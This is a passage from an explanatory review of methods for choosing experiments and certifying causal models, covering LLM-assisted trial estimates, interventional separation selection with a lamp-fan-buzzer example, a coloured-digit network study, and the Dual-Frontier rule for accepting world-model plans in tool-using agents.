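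Asking for predictions directly worked badly. In another dataset, on people arrested on drug charges, GPT-4o mini predicted that none of them would be arrested again, which was useless because the prediction was the same for everyone. The researchers instead showed the model two people at a time, asked which was more likely to be arrested again, and counted how often it chose each person. They asked about every pair in both orders because the model slightly favoured whoever came first.

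The gains in the vaccination trials were smaller. Batistoni and colleagues' estimator takes the effect measured in a labelled sample, whose outcomes the researchers know, and adjusts it using predictions for everyone else:

estimate = measured effect + weight × (predicted effect in the rest − predicted effect in the labelled sample)

A model that greatly exaggerates the effect does so in both samples, so most of its error cancels out. In Sweden, the effective sample size grew by a factor very close to 1/(1 − 0.75ρ²), where 0.75 is the share of participants outside the labelled sample and ρ measures how well the predictions track outcomes beyond what the trial's usual analysis already explains. GPT-4o's ρ reached 0.36, which increases the effective sample size by about 11%, even though its predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points.

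The largest gain in Sweden was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did almost as well. The researchers detected no gain in Ghana. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software to help researchers decide how to divide a budget between predictions and real participants.

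Spreading the sample across more villages would have helped far more in Ghana. The labelled sample was everyone in 45 villages, and neighbours tend to make the same decision, so each extra person in a village adds little information. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that measuring the same number of people across 134 villages would have helped as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

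## Which tests should be run, and when can testing stop?

In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, covering more villages would have helped far more than measuring more people in each. Similarly, when choosing between causal models, one trial for which plausible models predict different results is more useful than a thousand whose results they all predict equally well. Two methods from 2026 use this idea and include a rule for when to stop testing. One looks for interventions that distinguish between rival models, and the other checks whether a world model is accurate enough to justify a particular change of plan.

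### Testing where the candidates disagree

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose *interventional separation selection*. It works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the data so far.
2. Find an intervention, within a cost limit, for which at least two candidates predict different results. Run it, choosing the cheapest if there are several.
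3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

Suppose a box has a lamp, a fan and a buzzer. One switch powers the lamp and the fan, so an onlooker has only seen all three devices on or all three off. Three candidate explanations fit this record: the lamp alone controls the buzzer, the fan alone controls it, or the buzzer sounds when either is on. The switch is now on, and forcing a device off takes one unit of effort. The table shows what each candidate predicts.

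| Intervention | Cost | Follows the lamp | Follows the fan | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the lamp off | 1 | Silence | Sound | Sound |
| Force the fan off | 1 | Sound | Silence | Sound |
| Force both off | 2 | Silence | Silence | Silence |

With a cost limit of 2, the experimenter might start by forcing the lamp off. If the buzzer goes silent, only "follows the lamp" remains, and testing stops. If the buzzer keeps sounding, two candidates remain, and forcing the fan off separates them. The experimenter never forces both off, because the buzzer would be silent under all three candidates.

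Now suppose the fan cools the box and must stay on. The only permitted test is to force the lamp off. If the buzzer keeps sounding, testing stops with two candidates left. They have different wiring but predict the same result for every permitted intervention, so the experimenter can use either one for those interventions.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the true model is on the initial list, it never makes a wrong prediction, so it survives the testing. The survivors all agree on every intervention within the limit, so they all agree with the true model. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this result a *certificate*. Anyone can check that testing was right to stop without knowing which survivor is true.

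Each test removes at least one candidate, so a list of N candidates needs at most N − 1 tests. If every test has two possible results and the candidates make C different sets of predictions within the limit, no method is guaranteed to finish in fewer than log₂C tests. For the box, both rules need at most two tests.

Finding a test can be harder than running it. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention within a given budget can distinguish two models is NP-complete, even when every variable is on or off and has at most two direct causes. The search can become impractical for large models, although it stays manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables. The experimenter must also consider every model that fits the data, because if they check only a sample, a model outside it may still disagree with the models that remain after testing.

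### The coloured-digit experiment

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. One digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is "large" if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could find the answer from the digits' shapes or their colours.

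Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. Labels based on colour also disagree with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, which suggests that the networks had learned to rely on colour. Training on more images of the same kind did not reduce the error. When each digit had a one-in-ten chance of a random colour during training, the error on edited images fell to 3%.

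The researchers next tested whether they could identify what information a network uses. They built networks that summarise each digit as a single number before producing an answer, and they left open how that number depends on shape and colour. This gave an infinite set of small candidate causal models of the network. They set the cost of swapping a digit at 1 and measured the cost of recolouring one on a scale where changing pure green to pure red is also 1.

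With a cost limit of 0.5, about 212 recolourings of each image were possible. The method had to test an average of 13.6 of them to certify the network's output probability to within 0.05 on all 212. With a limit of 1, it had to test 37.6 of about 757. Testing recolourings at random until the same stopping condition held took about eight times as many tests at the lower limit.

The researchers then ran every permitted edit to check the certificates. The true description of the network was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and all certificates for those images were correct. For the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

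Each of these certificates covers edits to a single image, so a new image needs new tests. They also cover only what the network does with an edited image, not whether its answer is right. The networks were unusually easy to describe because each digit's summary was in a known place. In most networks, researchers would first have to find the corresponding activations.

### When the true model is missing

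The proof fails if the true model was never among the candidates. Suppose the power switch in the box feeds the buzzer directly, so the lamp and the fan have no effect on it. The buzzer keeps sounding when the experimenter forces only the lamp off, and again when the experimenter forces only the fan off. Only the "either one" model survives, so testing stops. That model predicts silence with both devices off, but the buzzer would still sound. Forcing both off is the only test that would expose the mistake, and the procedure skips that test because all the candidates predict the same result.

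Khanzadeh and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure by building three networks in which the rest of the network ignored the number summarising the pointer and read the pointer through a separate route. In every candidate, however, this number mattered. When the researchers allowed edits to both the number and the image, with a cost limit of 1, the method stopped with a void certificate in 97% of runs.

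Random checks offer some protection. The researchers randomly chose up to 20 permitted interventions that the method had not tried and compared the results with the survivors' predictions. The checks exposed 69% of the void certificates. In the box, random checks would eventually force both devices off.

The number of checks needed depends on how often the surviving model is wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of the permitted interventions, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding an error, and about 60 are needed for a 95% chance. If it is wrong on 1%, about 300 are needed for the same 95% chance. Passing the checks therefore shows that errors are probably rare, which may not be enough if a single error would be a disaster.

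### Noisy results

In the examples so far, one wrong prediction was enough to discard a candidate model. But with the original type-A and type-B boxes, one silent round after someone forces the lamp on refutes neither model, because both allow some silent rounds. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a stopping rule for such cases. For each rival to the current best model, the rule multiplies the number of trials of each intervention by the average evidence that one such trial gives against the rival, then adds up the results. Testing can stop when every rival's total is high enough.

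The usual measure of this evidence is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If model A is right, each round with the lamp forced on gives an average of 0.19 units of evidence against model B, which predicts a sound half the time. The average is only 0.0003 units against a rival that predicts a sound in 79% of rounds rather than model A's 80%, so ruling out that rival takes more than 600 times as many rounds. It is therefore sensible to decide in advance how large a difference matters and to ignore any rival closer to model A than that.

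### Why failures do not show what to fix

An agent that plans with a world model can fail because the model predicted badly or because the planner used a good prediction badly. A bad model needs more data, while a bad planner needs a better search method. As mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues proved that a record of failures may not show whether to fix the model or the planner. Their proof amounts to the following example.

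A machine has three buttons, and lighting a green lamp earns 1 point. Button 1 never lights the lamp, and button 3 always does. A planner considers only buttons 1 and 2. Its world model predicts that neither will light the lamp, and the planner breaks ties by pressing button 1, so it presses button 1 every time and always fails.

If button 2 always works, a correct world model would have led the planner to press it, so the whole loss is due to the world model. If button 2 never works, a perfect world model would not have helped, and the whole loss is due to the planner's failure to consider button 3. If button 2 works 70% of the time, the world model accounts for 0.7 of the lost point and the planner for 0.3. The record is the same in every case, and the world model's predictions about the button the planner pressed were perfect, so only pressing button 2 would reveal the difference.

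Zhu and colleagues' Dual-Frontier method checks whether the evidence is strong enough to justify replacing a particular plan, called the reference, with a particular new one. It does this without assigning blame.

### When a predicted advantage is large enough

Dual-Frontier accepts the new plan only if

predicted advantage − bound on the world model's error − bound on the estimation error > 0

The *estimation error* arises because the planner simulates each plan a limited number of times. If the predicted advantage is promising but too small to pass, the method collects more evidence about the world model instead of changing the plan.

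The bound on the world model's error comes from a theorem. Suppose a plan lasts H steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and the world model's error is at most ε_r for any reward and at most ε_p for the probability of any set of next states. Then the predicted total reward of any plan is wrong by at most

Hε_r + ½H(H − 1)Rε_p

If a plan has 10 steps, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a transition error of at most 0.01, its estimated value may be off by up to 0.45. A mistake about where the first step leads can affect the nine later rewards, a mistake about the second step can affect eight, and so on, which gives (9 + 8 + … + 1) × 0.01 = 0.45. The error can come close to this limit if the world model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling into a dead end with no further reward, which can make it underestimate the plan's value by 0.44.

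Both plans may be off by 0.45, in opposite directions, so their predicted difference may be off by 0.9. If the new plan has a predicted advantage of 1.2, its real advantage is at least 0.3, and the method accepts it. If the predicted advantage is 0.8, the new plan might be worse than the old one by 0.1, so there is no guarantee. (Both calculations assume that the planner simulated the plans often enough to make the estimation error negligible.)

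The bound grows quickly with the length of the plan. At 20 steps, the same transition error allows each plan to be off by 1.9 points out of a possible 20. At 100 steps, the formula gives 49.5 out of 100, so no realistic advantage could pass. Long plans therefore need either a much more accurate world model or a version of the rule that decides separately at each step and keeps the reference action unless the agent can certify a better one.

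General accuracy is a poor substitute for this comparison. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.495, and the world model predicts 0.5 and 0.505. The model is off by at most 0.01, but it ranks the worse action higher. Another model might get every next state wrong because it always predicts the wrong colour for an indicator light, yet still rank every plan correctly because the light has no effect on the reward.

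### What a guarantee costs

The example took the transition error of 0.01 for granted, but somebody has to measure it. Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples for an environment with D states and m combinations of state and action. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the number of samples needed for each combination is

n > (2/s²) × [D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)]

With 10 states, 40 combinations, 95% confidence and a margin s of 0.1, this comes to about 3,000 samples per combination, or 120,000 in all.

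To get the margin, however, we subtract the possible effect of the world model's true error from the plan's advantage, then divide by H(H − 1) when rewards are between 0 and 1. For a 10-step plan, a margin of 0.1 means a remaining advantage of 9 points out of a possible 10. The plan in the example had a guaranteed advantage of 0.3 points, a margin of only 0.0033. Certifying it this way would take about 2.7 million samples for each combination, or 108 million in all.

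Testing the two plans directly would take far fewer steps. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for this case. If the new plan beats the old one by an average of 1.2 points in real trials, about 420 pairs of trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is better. If the average margin is 0.3 points, the number rises to about 6,700 pairs, or about 134,000 steps.

Auditing the whole world model makes more sense when people will use it for many decisions, because the same evidence can support all of them. In one simulated test with 200 comparisons, a shared audit needed 664 samples, while a fresh audit for each comparison needed 350,400 in total. But the shared audit requires people to list every state and be able to try every action in each one repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator or a small machine but usually not with patients or traffic.

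Small differences take many samples to detect, as in the trials described earlier, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the samples can avoid this. If two plans are nearly equal, it may be better to stop testing and use either, since choosing the worse one would do little harm.

### Results in simulated worlds and tool use

Zhu and colleagues tested Dual-Frontier in simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. When they accepted every change that the world model predicted would help, they made a harmful change in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. Requiring the predicted advantage to exceed the possible error reduced this to 0.3%. When data were scarce, the strictest form of this rule sometimes allowed no changes.

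They also tried the rule on language models that use software tools. An agent chose a tool and its settings, and a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, generated a revision and predicted its consequences. Because the states of such a system cannot be listed, they estimated the error bound by comparing predicted advantages with real ones on a fifth of the tasks. The table shows the average success rate on the remaining tasks from three benchmarks.

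| Rule for accepting revisions | Llama-3.1-8B agent | Qwen3-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Accept if the world model is confident | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Accept if its repeated outputs agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Always trusting the world model hurt performance most on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the Llama agent's success rate fell from 69.1% to 22.5%. It slightly helped that agent on the other two benchmarks.

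However, the published figures are inconsistent. On the Berkeley benchmark, the confidence rule reportedly accepted 99.5% of the revisions for the Llama agent. Its success rate should therefore be within half a percentage point of the 22.5% for always accepting, but the reported rate is 35.1%. Dual-Frontier reportedly accepted 55.6% of the same revisions and kept the agent's own answer in the other 44.4% of tasks. Even if all of those answers were right and it had accepted every correct revision, its success rate could not exceed 66.9%, but the reported figure is 78.1%. Any of these figures could be wrong, including the 22.5% for always accepting. The tool-use results are therefore weak evidence of how much the method helps.

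The guarantee for tool use is also weaker than the one for small simulated worlds. It depends on new tasks resembling the ones used to estimate the error. It also limits the share of all tasks in which the rule accepts a harmful change, not the share of accepted changes that are harmful. If the limit is 5% and the rule accepts a change in 10% of tasks, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful.

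### Older methods of choosing experiments

By the 1960s, statisticians were designing experiments to tell rival models apart. A common approach is to choose the experiment with the highest *expected information*, which is the average amount by which it would reduce uncertainty. Khanzadeh and colleagues trace this approach to Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. If the three candidates for the lamp-and-fan box are equally likely, forcing the lamp off gives 0.92 bits of information on average, and forcing both devices off gives none.

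The older approach to choosing tests works about as well as the new one. Khanzadeh and colleagues compared them in a simpler version of the digit experiment, with two colours and 64 candidates, by counting how many variables each method changed before it could issue a certificate. Choosing the separating test that changed the fewest variables took 8.6 changes on average, as did choosing the test that gave the most information per variable changed. Random tests took 25.9. Someone who knew the right answer from the start would still have needed 7.0 changes to prove it.

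The main difference is when testing stops. Many older methods stop after a fixed number of experiments or when the money runs out, even if the surviving models still make different predictions. An information-based method could use the new stopping rule, because when results are not noisy, a test's expected information is zero exactly when the test separates no candidates. But the method would have to consider every candidate, and large-scale versions usually use an approximation or a sample. Both approaches also share a limitation, since neither would ever choose to force both devices off.

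Averages can also hide a rare but serious possibility. Suppose one model, which has a 1% probability of being correct, predicts that a load will break a test beam, and all the others predict that the beam will hold. Adding the load gives only 0.08 bits of information on average, so almost any other test looks better. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) instead chooses interventions by the worst disagreement between models, which would give this test higher priority.

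Much of the earlier work aimed to discover a complete causal graph. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), Eberhardt and colleagues showed in the mid-2000s that n − 1 interventions are enough for n variables and are sometimes necessary. This applies when each experiment changes one variable and the system has no hidden common causes. If each experiment can randomise many variables at once, log₂n + 1 are enough. For 16 variables, that means 15 experiments in the first case and 5 in the second. These numbers assume that each experiment is large enough to make chance negligible. They are also for finding the whole graph, whereas Dual-Frontier may need evidence about only two plans.

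An agent can also choose tests while it explores. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers environments where a causal link exists only in some conditions. For example, pushing a door opens it unless the door is locked. An agent that has only pushed unlocked doors may wrongly conclude that pushing always works. The paper's agent earns a reward for visiting situations where it is unsure which links exist, then changes one variable and checks what else changes.

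The largest gain among six settings was in a simulated chemistry task, where the full agent predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy, compared with 48% for a version without the interventional checks. In three of the settings, the difference was under two percentage points, and in one of those the version without checks did slightly better. The results also varied a good deal between runs, so the benefit of the checks is uncertain.

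*ACE* cites benchmarks in which language models struggled with long sequences of experimental decisions, despite their training on text about many experiments. It trains a model to plan experiments by showing it the best and worst of several proposed interventions.

### When interventions are dangerous, costly or impossible

Interventional separation selection can take into account an intervention's danger as well as its monetary cost. If it penalises danger, it selects safer interventions first, and a strict limit excludes the most dangerous ones. But the certificate covers only interventions within that limit. In the digit experiment, the tests left the networks' responses to larger colour changes almost completely undetermined. Similarly, a trial of doses up to 10 milligrams certifies nothing about a 50-milligram dose without an assumption about how the effect continues at higher doses.

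Checking a fact can sometimes replace a dangerous test. One of Khanzadeh and colleagues' theorems covers cases like an alarm that sounds if any of three pumps is running or if its own contact is stuck. When all three pumps are running, testing whether the contact is stuck would require stopping them all at once. Someone could instead open the alarm and look at the contact while the pumps run. But facts about the present state cannot settle every disagreement. For example, confirming that the power is on does not show whether a buzzer follows the lamp or the fan.

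Accidental failures may also make some experiments unnecessary. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain reactions, in which each component can set off others. If every component sometimes fails by itself, passive data can replace the blocking experiments, because rounds in which a component fails can show the same effects as rounds in which someone blocked it. If the lamp in the box occasionally burns out while the power is on, we can tell from those rounds whether the buzzer needs the lamp. This works only if no hidden common cause, such as damp, affects both the lamp and the buzzer.

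When no data are available, experts may be able to rule out some candidates. An engineer who designed the box, for example, could make much of the testing unnecessary. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) chooses questions for an expert much as information-based methods choose experiments. But a confident expert who is wrong could remove the true model from the list, which would void any later certificate. It is safer to treat the expert's answers as evidence that later tests can overturn.

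Some decisions can be made without telling the remaining candidates apart. Zhu and colleagues show that a new plan is safe to accept if it beats the reference in every world that fits the evidence, even if those worlds differ in many other ways. Someone who wants to silence the buzzer can force both the lamp and the fan off, because all three candidates predict that this will work. As before, the plan fails if the power switch feeds the buzzer directly, so the decision depends on having the right candidates.

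If no plan passes and no further test is possible, Dual-Frontier keeps the reference plan. This is reasonable when the reference is known to be tolerable, but it can mean rejecting a much better plan. In the 10-step example, a plan with a predicted advantage of 0.8 might be worse than the reference by 0.1 or better by as much as 1.7. A doctor whose current treatment is failing might reasonably take that chance, even though the world model's predictions don't guarantee an improvement.
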